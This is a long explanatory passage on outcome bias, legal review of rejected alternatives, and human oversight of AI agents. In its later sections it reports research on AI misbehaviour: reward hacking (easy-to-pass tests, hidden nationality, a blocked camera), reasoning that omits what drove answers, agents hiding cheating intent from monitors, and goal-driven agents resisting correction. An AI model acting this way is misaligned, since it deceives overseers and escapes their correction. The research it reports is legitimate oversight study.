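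Knowing the outcome can also distort a judgment when the odds are beyond dispute. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8 percent of patients. His physician went ahead with it. The students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when they were told the man survived and −0.05 when they were told he died. Seven of the eight students who were asked said that outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

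Another of their experiments used gambles to test whether the outcome of a rejected option affects how people rate a decision. In one case, a man took a certain $200 over an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Over four such pairs, the outcome of the rejected option shifted ratings by 5.0 points, about half as much as the outcomes people actually received. So the auditor will probably think better of the buyer if a cheaper firm she turned down has since gone bankrupt, even though she couldn't have known that it would.

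*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. They rated the decision 1.78 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Ratings were also lower after a failure among the 44 participants who said outcomes should not count. But unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most participants thought outcomes should count, and the average answer to that question was above 4 out of 5. Some of the gap may therefore come from a belief that outcomes are part of what makes a decision good, rather than from participants failing to apply their own standard.

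It is sometimes reasonable to use the outcome because, as Baron and Hershey point out, it can be evidence of what the decision-maker knew, particularly if she has a motive to hide it. Suppose half of all assistants search carefully, and that a careful search leads to a bad supplier 10 percent of the time and a careless one 30 percent. Cracked housings then raise the chance that the search was careless from 50 to 75 percent. If the auditor has a complete and trustworthy log of the search, she learns nothing more from the cracks about how careful it was.

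An auditor can learn much more from a series of outcomes than from a single one. Over 30 independent orders, a careful assistant would choose three bad suppliers on average, and a careless one would choose nine. An auditor who investigated every assistant with seven or more would catch about 84 percent of the careless ones and fewer than 3 percent of the careful ones. This works only if the assistants' orders are about equally difficult, since an assistant that handles the riskiest purchases will have more failures however well it searches.

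### Judging the procedure or the result

Since one result is weak evidence, the auditor might instead judge how the buyer reached her decision. Psychologists call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability, in which people answer only for results. In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability and concluded that only some kinds of it make people think more carefully. People are most likely to think carefully if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in the process than in any particular result.

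People who have already committed to a decision tend to look for arguments to defend themselves. A buyer who learns only after signing that she must document her choice will therefore produce a better file but keep the same supplier. People also tend to shift toward their audience's views when they know them, so a buyer who knows beforehand that the auditor likes to see three quotations may collect three without looking hard for a good one.

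Later experiments suggest that the benefit also depends on the task. In three studies, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*) found that process accountability improved judgments when each piece of information counted separately, but had no such advantage when the meaning of one piece depended on the others. For example, a buyer can check separately whether a firm meets her limits on price, delivery and defects, but whether a low price reflects efficiency or desperation depends on what else she knows about the firm.

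*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments and found no overall difference in performance between outcome and process accountability. Process accountability led to better performance on simple tasks, by 0.96 standard deviations, and outcome accountability did so on complex tasks, by 0.48. These figures warrant caution because results varied widely even within the simple-task and complex-task groups, all the experiments took place in laboratories, and only three used simple tasks. The paper also reports 1,080 participants in total, but the group sizes in its table add up to 1,362, and the table lists the same sizes for two unrelated experiments.

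Other evidence favours process accountability on complex tasks. *How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020) describes an eye-tracking study of project funding in which people who answered for their process made better decisions than those who answered for outcomes. Many of the experiments that favour process accountability lasted one session and used problems whose answers the researchers knew. Their results apply better to a purchasing department with a well-tested checklist than to one buying from a market that changes every year, where a buyer may have to depart from the checklist to find a good supplier.

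### How courts treat the options not taken

Courts face the auditor's problem with more at stake, and American law has several answers to it.

| Standard | What the court examines | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Business judgment rule | How company directors informed themselves | Soundly chosen |
| Chenery doctrine | The reasons a government agency gave when it acted | Soundly chosen |
| Environmental review | Whether an agency studied a reasonable range of alternatives | Soundly chosen |
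| Less discriminatory alternatives | Whether another option would have met the same need with less harm to a protected group | A limited form of best available |

Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted in good faith, had adequate information and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless someone rebuts that presumption, the court won't ask whether another choice would have been better. It still requires the decision to have had a rational business purpose, which is a very low standard.

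The directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railcars, lost this protection in Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985). Their chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had proposed a price of $55 a share to the investor Jay Pritzker. Van Gorkom based the price on what a buyer could finance, without establishing what the company was worth. The board approved the sale after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute oral presentation. The directors had no valuation study and had not read the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that they had been grossly negligent in informing themselves.

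The court did not find that $55 was too low. The directors argued that the price was 48 percent above the last market price, and that no better offer had succeeded in the months that followed. The court answered that a premium over the market price doesn't establish what a company is worth, and that the terms of the deal had prevented a real test of the market. Dellsén's formula supports the second point, because restrictions on approaching other bidders make a search less likely to find a better offer if one exists.

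A year later, in Revlon, the same court required directors selling control of a company to seek the best price reasonably available. In practice, judges ask whether the directors made reasonable efforts to get that price, so they are again testing whether the buyer was soundly chosen rather than whether it was the best available.

Under the Chenery doctrine, a court can't uphold a government agency's decision on grounds the agency didn't rely on when it made the decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a utility company's managers benefit from shares they bought during its reorganisation. It relied on earlier court decisions that, according to the Supreme Court, didn't support the refusal. In 1943 the Court declined to uphold the order on other grounds and sent the case back. The Commission reached the same result, this time for reasons drawn from its own experience,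 so the public had an explanation from the body responsible for the decision. The Court upheld the new order in 1947.

A missing alternative can also show that the reasoning was unsound. In 1983 the Supreme Court reviewed an agency's decision to drop a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. The agency had concluded that the automatic belts might not do much good, but it had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court found the decision arbitrary without deciding that an airbag rule would have been better. Similarly, an auditor can fault the buyer for overlooking an obvious supplier without showing that she should have bought from it.

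The National Environmental Policy Act goes further and requires agencies to put the alternatives in writing. An agency that plans a major action with significant environmental effects must discuss a reasonable range of feasible alternatives that meet the proposal's purpose, along with the effects of doing nothing. The Supreme Court explained in 1989 that the Act prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so an agency may study a less damaging route for a road and still build the more damaging one.

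An agency can leave very few alternatives to consider by defining a project's purpose narrowly. When the city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to build a dam and reservoir, the Army Corps of Engineers defined the purpose as supplying water to the city and a neighbouring water district from a single source. That excluded any plan to supply them separately. In 1997 a federal appeals court rejected the Corps's review because the Corps had never examined whether a single source was necessary.

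Courts now have less room to object to what an agency left out of an environmental review. Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the 3,600-page environmental statement for not studying the effects of more drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. The majority held that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects and that courts should defer substantially to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of its review. The dispute was about effects, but the same deference applies to which alternatives an agency considers feasible and how closely it examines them.

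The written rules have also been cut back. For decades, government-wide regulations called the discussion of alternatives the heart of an environmental statement. The White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew those regulations effective April 2025 and finalized the withdrawal in January 2026. Agencies now work from the Act and their own procedures. The Act still requires statements to discuss alternatives, but since 2023 it has generally limited them to 150 pages, or 300 for exceptionally complex proposals, and given agencies two years to finish them.

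### The case for deference and its weakness

Judges have good reasons to leave most choices alone. They usually know less about railways or railcar leasing than the people they review, and every alternative they require someone to study takes time and money. They also know how the decision turned out. The legal scholar Jeffrey Rachlinski argued in 1998 that courts seem to recognise hindsight bias and work around it, for example through the business judgment rule. Since people can't reliably ignore an outcome when told to, it may be safer to ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on it, such as whether the directors had read the agreement.

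Judging by results can also make people too cautious. Suppose one supplier has a 90 percent chance of saving the company €20,000 and a 10 percent chance of costing it €30,000, while another will save €5,000 for certain. The first saves €15,000 on average. A buyer who expects blame for any loss will choose the second, even though it saves €10,000 less on average, and auditors are unlikely to object because the choice never shows a loss.

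Judging the procedure can mislead a reviewer because a thin search can leave a tidy record. An assistant can look at three firms, two of them unsuitable, and write an orderly comparison with a clear winner. After Van Gorkom, boards selling a company routinely paid an investment bank for an opinion that the price was fair. Such an opinion can contain real analysis, but it also protects the directors, and a board that has already settled on a buyer can get one too.

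Records also lose value as evidence once people know that reviewers will check them. Suppose half of buyers search carefully and always leave a tidy record. If one in ten careless buyers also leaves one, a tidy record raises the chance that the buyer searched carefully from 50 to 91 percent. If eight in ten do, it raises the chance only to 56 percent. The auditor would do better to check something that is hard to arrange afterward, such as a log with reliable dates, or a few rejected offers drawn from it at random.

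I think reviewers have the strongest reason to defer when the decision-maker bears much of the loss or will face the same reviewer many times, because a series of bad results would eventually expose a careless search for alternatives. They have less reason to defer on a single large decision whose losses fall on other people, since a court that looks only at the record may never learn that the search was inadequate.

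### Lending models and the alternatives a lender did not use

Lending is a harder case because whether a lender complied with the law can depend on the alternatives it rejected. A lender trains a statistical model to predict which applicants will repay. Many models can predict about equally well, yet they make different predictions for individual applicants and may approve different shares of Black and white applicants. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas called this model multiplicity and discussed its legal and practical consequences in 2022. The lender tries some of these models, but the regulator sees only the one it uses.

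In American law, a neutral policy has a disparate impact when it burdens a protected group more than others. Where the law recognises disparate impact claims, a case usually has three steps.

1. The claimant shows that the policy causes a disparity.
2. The lender shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need.

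The third step tests whether any other model, including one the lender never tried, would serve the lender about as well with a smaller disparity. This is a limited form of "best available". But the claimant generally has to produce the alternative, whereas an auditor who doubts that a supplier is the best on the market doesn't have to name a better one.

To prove that a less discriminatory alternative doesn't exist, a lender has to rule out every other model. Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun showed in 2024 how to search certain simple classes of model exhaustively, so that a lender can certify that a class contains no such alternative. Like the certificate for the production plan, this proof covers only the problem as stated. A model of another type, or one that uses applicants' rent payments, could still be less discriminatory.

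A general bound is easy to derive but usually too loose to help. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally large, and 80 percent of one and 70 percent of the other would repay. In each group, the share a model approves differs from the share that would repay by at most the model's error rate for that group. The gap in approval rates is therefore at least 10 points minus the sum of the two error rates. If the model is 97 percent accurate overall, the error rates add up to 6 points, so the gap must be at least 4 points. At 95 percent accuracy or below, the bound allows a gap of zero, and predictions of who will repay are rarely more accurate than that.

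Most lenders would have to rely on a limited search. Training often involves random choices, so a lender can retrain the model and get a slightly different one. If it does this n times and keeps the model with the smallest gap, the chance that one more run would beat it is 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to be the best. After 99 runs, that chance is 1 percent. In 2025, Chris Hays and colleagues proposed a more informative stopping rule, which limits, with high probability, the improvement that more retraining could bring. Neither calculation covers models built in a different way.

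The optimizer's curse applies here too. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true gap of 8 points, and the lender measures each gap with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1 point. The smallest measured gap will be about 4.8 points, even though all the models are equally fair. Errors measured on the same applicants are not independent, so the false improvement would probably be smaller in practice, but both sides still need fresh data to confirm any apparent improvement. Benjamin Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas argued in 2025 that, partly for this reason, a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory model is inadequate and the law also needs a standard of reasonableness. They found mathematical and computational limits on the search for such models, but considered those limits weak.

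If a lender kept its data, a reviewer can train the rejected and untried models years later, an advantage the auditor of the housings doesn't have. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, reported that its examiners had done this with freely available software and had found potential alternatives to credit card lenders' models. To be fair, the reviewer should use only data and methods that were available when the lender chose its model.

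Even then, the two sides may disagree about what counts as serving the lender equally well. The law firm Relman Colfax monitored the online lender Upstart's model under an agreement with two advocacy groups. Its final report, in 2024, described an impasse over whether a less discriminatory model performed well enough to be a viable replacement. A small loss of accuracy might be measurement error or might cost the lender money, and searching through more models can't settle how much loss the lender should accept.

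Federal support for the whole disparate-impact test has weakened. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed to amend Regulation B, its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to state that the Act does not cover disparate impact. The amended rule would not require lenders to look for a less discriminatory model, so whether a lender had that duty under the rule for a particular loan depends on which version applied at the time.

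Other laws can still require a lender to look for alternatives. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and an agency can't overturn that decision by changing Regulation B. States also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included a failure to test its underwriting models for disparate impact. A lender that stopped looking for alternatives because of the federal changes could still have to explain that choice to a court or a state attorney general.

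## Approving what an AI system chose

A computer can easily log every page an AI shopping assistant opens, but the person approving the assistant's choice usually sees much less. For a purchase, she may see a product, a price and a button to confirm. A coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for a programmer, shows the command it wants to run or the lines it has changed. A planning assistant shows the plan. If the coding agent abandoned a different fix, or the shopping assistant never opened the second page of results, she would have to find that out from a log that may run to thousands of lines.

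*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes assistants, which draw up a shortlist for the shopper, from agents, which pick one product and ask her to approve it. Either may choose from a very large pool of products. Amazon's Shop Direct, for example, includes more than 100 million from over 400,000 outside merchants.

A shortlist shows the shopper more, but in the model of Guo and colleagues even an accurate one can leave her worse off. Suppose she counts differences in quality at only 60 percent of their value to her. A shop sells a good bread maker, worth €100 to her, for €62, and a poor one, worth €20, for €15. The €80 difference in quality feels like €48, slightly more than the €47 difference in price, so she buys the good one and gains €38. An assistant then finds a third, worth €85, for €50, and the price of the good one falls to €60. The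 assistant correctly shortlists these two. The €15 difference in quality feels like €9, less than the €10 difference in price, so she buys the cheaper one and gains €35 instead of the €40 she would have gained from the better one. An agent that chose for her would have avoided this mistake, but only because the model assumes that the agent knows what every product is worth to her and compares them all.

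### How far shopping agents look

Real agents often compare very few alternatives. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI assistants order meals or hire contractors for invented customers. An assistant searches, messages businesses, receives their offers and pays for one. The researchers know what each customer wants and what every business charges, so they can calculate the best purchase.

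In a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, raising the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced the customers' total benefit by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses was not associated with better purchases. With every model, the first business to make an offer won the order 60 to 100 percent of the time.

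Stopping at the first adequate offer makes little sense for a program that can send another message with almost no effort, since easier search should raise its standard. The researchers suspect that long lists led assistants to contact unsuitable businesses, whose early offers they then accepted. The models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so newer ones may do better. But when the assistants received the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, so a buyer has little reason to treat a large number of retrieved offers as a sign of a good search.

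In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested only how models choose, without any searching. They showed three models a mock shopping page with eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight kinds of product, they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions and randomly varying prices, ratings and badges. If Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product 4.5 percent of the time in the bottom right corner, it was about five times as likely to choose the same product in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column. For both models, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price.

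The agents also made mistakes when there was a right answer. When one of eight otherwise identical products was rated 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 about 15 percent. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to help. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a buyer who had learned to correct for the old preference would have had to adjust again.

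Other experiments disagree about how much order matters.

- *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shoppers chose the first option in 56.3 percent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 percent when little else distinguished the products. For price-sensitive models, a price difference of 3.2 percent or less was enough to cancel the advantage.
- When agents picked a software tool from two identical listings, in *Advertising to Agents* (2026), coming first raised a tool's share by 72 percentage points with two small OpenAI models. Claude preferred whichever came second.
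- Most language models showed little position bias when choosing among 48 songs in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), and less than people did.

These differences depend partly on how much information the agent had to tell the options apart. If two offers are identical, an agent that always takes the first loses nothing, so a large effect between identical listings is weak evidence of how much money a buyer would lose. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a more worrying cause. The researchers gave ten models a page of search results in which some documents supported a right answer and others a wrong one. Swapping the order of the documents changed how often nine of the models adopted the wrong answer by 7.6 to 66 points. When the models received every document in full at the start, the researchers detected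 no such effect in nine of the ten.

The order of documents seems to matter most when an agent has to decide which ones to open. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in 43 percent of the trials where it didn't open the right document, and in none of the 58 trials where it did. The model chose whether to open the right document, so the two groups of trials may have differed in other ways. Even an agent that weighs everything it reads quite fairly can be swayed by order if it stops reading too soon.

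The buyer can easily test for position bias by shuffling the list and having the assistant choose again. An assistant that chose only by position from eight offers would pick the same firm after one shuffle one time in eight, and after each of three shuffles one time in 512. If it keeps choosing the same firm, position probably didn't decide the choice. The test wouldn't detect a bias toward badges or flattering descriptions, because those move with the offer.

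Sellers may also pay for influence. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two preregistered experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. A persuasive shopping assistant made people much more likely to pick randomly chosen sponsored eBooks than ordinary search placement did. The two groups didn't differ significantly when they then chose between keeping the book and taking a dollar. The sponsored books may have suited people about as well, or a dollar may be too crude a measure to reveal a small loss.

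### Approving one request after another

A programmer who works with a coding agent may face an approval request every few seconds, whereas a shopper approves one purchase. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions.

| What respondents said | Share |
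|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely | 76.6% |

People probably overstate their own care, so actual practice may be worse than they report. One interviewee said that reading everything "defeats the point of being faster".

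Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 percent of its requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests may be harmless. They also describe a study by Yan, which is better evidence because it identified which actions went too far. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and they had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Letting participants write rules in advance blocked fewer of these actions than asking them about each one. Most of the rules required the agent to ask, so participants still had to make the same decisions later.

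Even a careful answer to an approval request establishes only whether the reviewer accepts the proposed action. A programmer who reads a command to edit one file can judge whether the edit is acceptable, but she can't tell from the command whether the agent had a simpler fix available. If she refuses, the agent may not learn whether she objects to the edit or to the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify which.

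About 74 percent of respondents also review the agent's changes afterwards, and 67 percent check its reasoning or logs. Yet 62.6 percent sometimes doubt that agents are doing what they claim.

### Which decisions to check

Checking everything is rarely practical. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three people to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to go through every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

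Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, test whether a second AI system, a monitor, can point the user to the decisions that most need checking. One of their tests uses 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor sees the session only up to that objection and has to identify the decision and the evidence for it.

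Eight models served as monitors. With the raw record, they found at least one of the key pieces of evidence in 34 to 55 percent of sessions. Sun and colleagues then grouped the record into what the user asked, what the agent did and what it replied, with links back to the source. All eight models improved, and the range rose to 37 to 61 percent. With the raw record, three of the models found key evidence less often in longer sessions, averaging 67 percent in the shortest third and 42 percent in the longest third.

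They also built the method into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, a new method had scored higher than the old one, but the agent had searched more widely for good settings for the new method. Codex did not mention this without the added review, but with it, Codex told the user that the new method might not fully explain the gain. Reviewers need to know how widely an agent searched, but five cases chosen to illustrate a tool can't show how often it would work. The 100 sessions are limited too, because they include only decisions that a user noticed and disliked. Sun and colleagues measured what monitors find, but we don't yet know whether people who get these warnings approve fewer bad decisions.

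### Seeing the recommendation first

A reviewer has usually read a proposal before she starts to think about it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

The effect can be large even among specialists. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

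| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists did not read the same images without suggestions, so some of the 12 images may have been harder to read. That is unlikely to explain a drop of 60 points.

One remedy is to make people commit to a view before they see the AI system's advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared several ways of doing this or otherwise slowing people down. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but the designs that helped participants most were the ones they liked least. In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first agreed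 with the AI system less often, whether it was right or wrong. Committing early seems to have made them more attached to their own opinion, which helps only if that opinion is better than the advice.

The buyer of housings can't easily judge for herself which supplier is best, because she hasn't seen the market. She can still decide on her limits and trade-offs before she opens the assistant's page, which also protects her against decoys.

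### What written reasoning leaves out

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not show why they chose as they did. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. To test this, they add something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, then check whether it does and whether the reasoning mentions it.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models by either giving them example questions whose correct answer was always option A or adding a remark that suggested a wrong answer. Both methods made the models more likely to choose the wrong option, and the suggestion cut one model's accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the source of the bias. The models instead gave plausible reasons for the wrong option.

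Models trained to reason at length before answering disclose what influenced their answers more often than other models, but they still usually leave it out. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that admitted it, so a reviewer shouldn't take length as a sign of honesty. The research agents that selected favourable results while claiming not to are a more recent example of this failure.

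Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitor that read an agent's reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. But when they penalised the agent for revealing an intention to cheat in its reasoning, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Also in 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models struggled to hide their intentions when a task was too hard to do without written reasoning.

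These findings are consistent if reasoning reveals most about what an agent has to work out step by step. The reasoning would probably show traces of an elaborate plan to favour one supplier, but it may contain nothing about a slight lean towards the first offer on the page, which needs no working out. In the experiments by Allouah and colleagues, an offer's position had large effects even though the prompt told agents to explain their reasons before choosing. The buyer will learn more about this kind of influence by shuffling the offers than by reading the explanation.

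### Comparing options instead of defending one

A contrastive explanation gives reasons for choosing one option over another. Tim Miller, a computer scientist who surveyed research on explanation in philosophy and psychology in 2019, concluded that people who ask why usually want this kind of explanation. Suppose the buyer asks why the assistant chose the firm at €4.10 over her current supplier, and the assistant replies, "It charges 30 cents less and delivers a week sooner." That may not be the assistant's real reason, but she can check both facts, and they are relevant to her decision either way.

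In a 2025 study of 628 people, Buçinca and colleagues tested a system that predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how its own choice differed. People who received these explanations later made better decisions on their own than people who received ordinary ones, and their decisions while using the system were no worse. But the explanations compared the system's choice with an option the person already had in mind. A buyer can't ask for a comparison with a firm she has never heard of, and if the assistant picks the rival firm, it can pick a weak one.

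Miller proposed a larger change in 2023, which he called evaluative AI. The system makes no recommendation. The person considers one or more options, and the system gives evidence for and against each, so she has no verdict to accept or reject. Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this in 2024, in which people estimated house prices. Their system measured each piece of evidence by its weight, defined as

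log [P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | hypothesis is false)]

A feature four times as common among expensive houses as among others has a weight of log 4 in favour of "this house is expensive", and one a quarter as common has the same weight against it. People who saw this evidence made more accurate decisions than people who got a recommendation. They relied less on the system when it was wrong, but were slightly more likely to ignore it when it was right.

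An earlier experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues was less favourable. People used a language model to help them judge whether factual claims were true. When the model explained only one verdict and that verdict was wrong, the explanation misled them. Arguments for both sides helped, but people did no better with them than with passages from a search engine. A fluent argument can be as persuasive for a false claim as for a true one, whereas Le and colleagues attached a calculated weight to each piece of evidence.

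Both experiments gave people only a few possible answers. With three hundred suppliers, somebody has to decide which ones the buyer will see evidence about, and if the assistant decides, it can leave out a good firm before she has compared any. Evaluative AI would help her choose among the firms she sees, but it would give her no reason to think that they include the best one examined.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

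The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for some systems. Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include systems for screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. An assistant that buys pump housings would normally fall outside it, while one that shortlists accountants for a hiring manager would probably fall within it. The company that provides the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, the people doing so must be able to

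- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

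Article 14 doesn't explicitly require a system to show the options it rejected. A hiring manager might have every ability Article 14 lists and still not know whether the system dropped a stronger applicant. Sterz and colleagues, as cited by Faas and colleagues, say that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control and the right intentions. A manager who sees only one name can reject it but lacks some of that knowledge. One could argue that she can't interpret the output "best candidate" correctly without knowing how many people the system compared, but courts haven't settled how much Article 14 requires here.

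These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date is December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

### When approval is what the system learns from

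So far the reviewer has judged an assistant that was already trained. Her approval can also shape the assistant, because developers train many AI systems to produce what human judges rate highly.

In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasted this with an agent that pursues a fixed goal. If its designers get the goal slightly wrong, that agent has a reason to resist correction, because correction would stop it from achieving the goal. Arthur has no such reason as long as Hugh would disapprove of its resisting.

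One objection is that Arthur can be no wiser than Hugh. Christiano answered that Hugh could use AI assistants when he rates actions, so his judgement could improve along with Arthur's abilities. Wide searches are also a problem because of the optimizer's curse. If Arthur compares a million actions by their predicted rating, the winner is likely to be one that Hugh overrates or whose rating Arthur overestimates.

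Hugh may also not know enough about how Arthur produced its work. Christiano described this in 2016 as the problem of informed oversight. Suppose an agent is rewarded for writing good original stories, but copies an obscure one from a huge library. Even an overseer cleverer than the agent might reward the copy, because recognising it would mean comparing the story with everything in the library. If she could see which books the agent had opened, she might catch the copying quickly. Christiano argues that an overseer needs access to what the agent knows, as well as good judgement.

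The buyer is in a very similar position, since her page can look the same whether the assistant compared forty firms or copied one from a directory. If she rewards the page, training doesn't favor the careful search. It may even favor the careless one if searching takes time that the assistant could spend making the page look better.

A 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues suggests that this worry is realistic. They trained language models on human approval, then asked people to judge the models' answers within three to ten minutes. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems. People with more time would presumably have caught more errors, but few reviewers have much more than ten minutes for each proposal.

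### MONA

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind use approval more cautiously in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They wanted to prevent a system from learning multi-step plans that earn a high reward in ways nobody intended. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to rewards. If a strange first step makes a large reward possible at the tenth step, the system learns to take that first step, even if nobody understands why it works.

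1. The system takes an action.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, rates how useful the action is likely to be for the rest of the task. The rating must not depend on what happens later.
3. The system learns from that rating and any immediate reward for the action.
4. Rewards from later steps do not affect how it learns to take this one.

Ordinary training teaches a system to choose the action a<sub>t</sub> that maximises the expected value of r<sub>t</sub> + r<sub>t+1</sub> + r<sub>t+2</sub> and so on, where r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t. MONA trains the system to choose the action that maximises r<sub>t</sub> + A(a<sub>t</sub>), where A is the overseer's approval. The system can still follow long plans, but only because the overseer looks ahead when rating each step.

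Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded the model when the program passed the model's tests, so the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, an overseer judged the tests before any program existed, and the model kept writing useful ones.

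In the second, a model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality and then decide on each loan from the summary. The reward favoured decisions that discriminated by nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its summaries. MONA removed this incentive because the later decision no longer affected how the model learned to summarise.

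The third was a simple grid on which an agent could push boxes into a hole. Its designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected one going in. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push in more, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

These tasks are small, and the researchers built a trick into each one. Another experiment, in an appendix, was inconclusive. Two agents competed in a series of auctions and could have profited by agreeing to bid low. Agents given ordinary training often tried this but then settled into bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did, so MONA had no lasting collusion to prevent.

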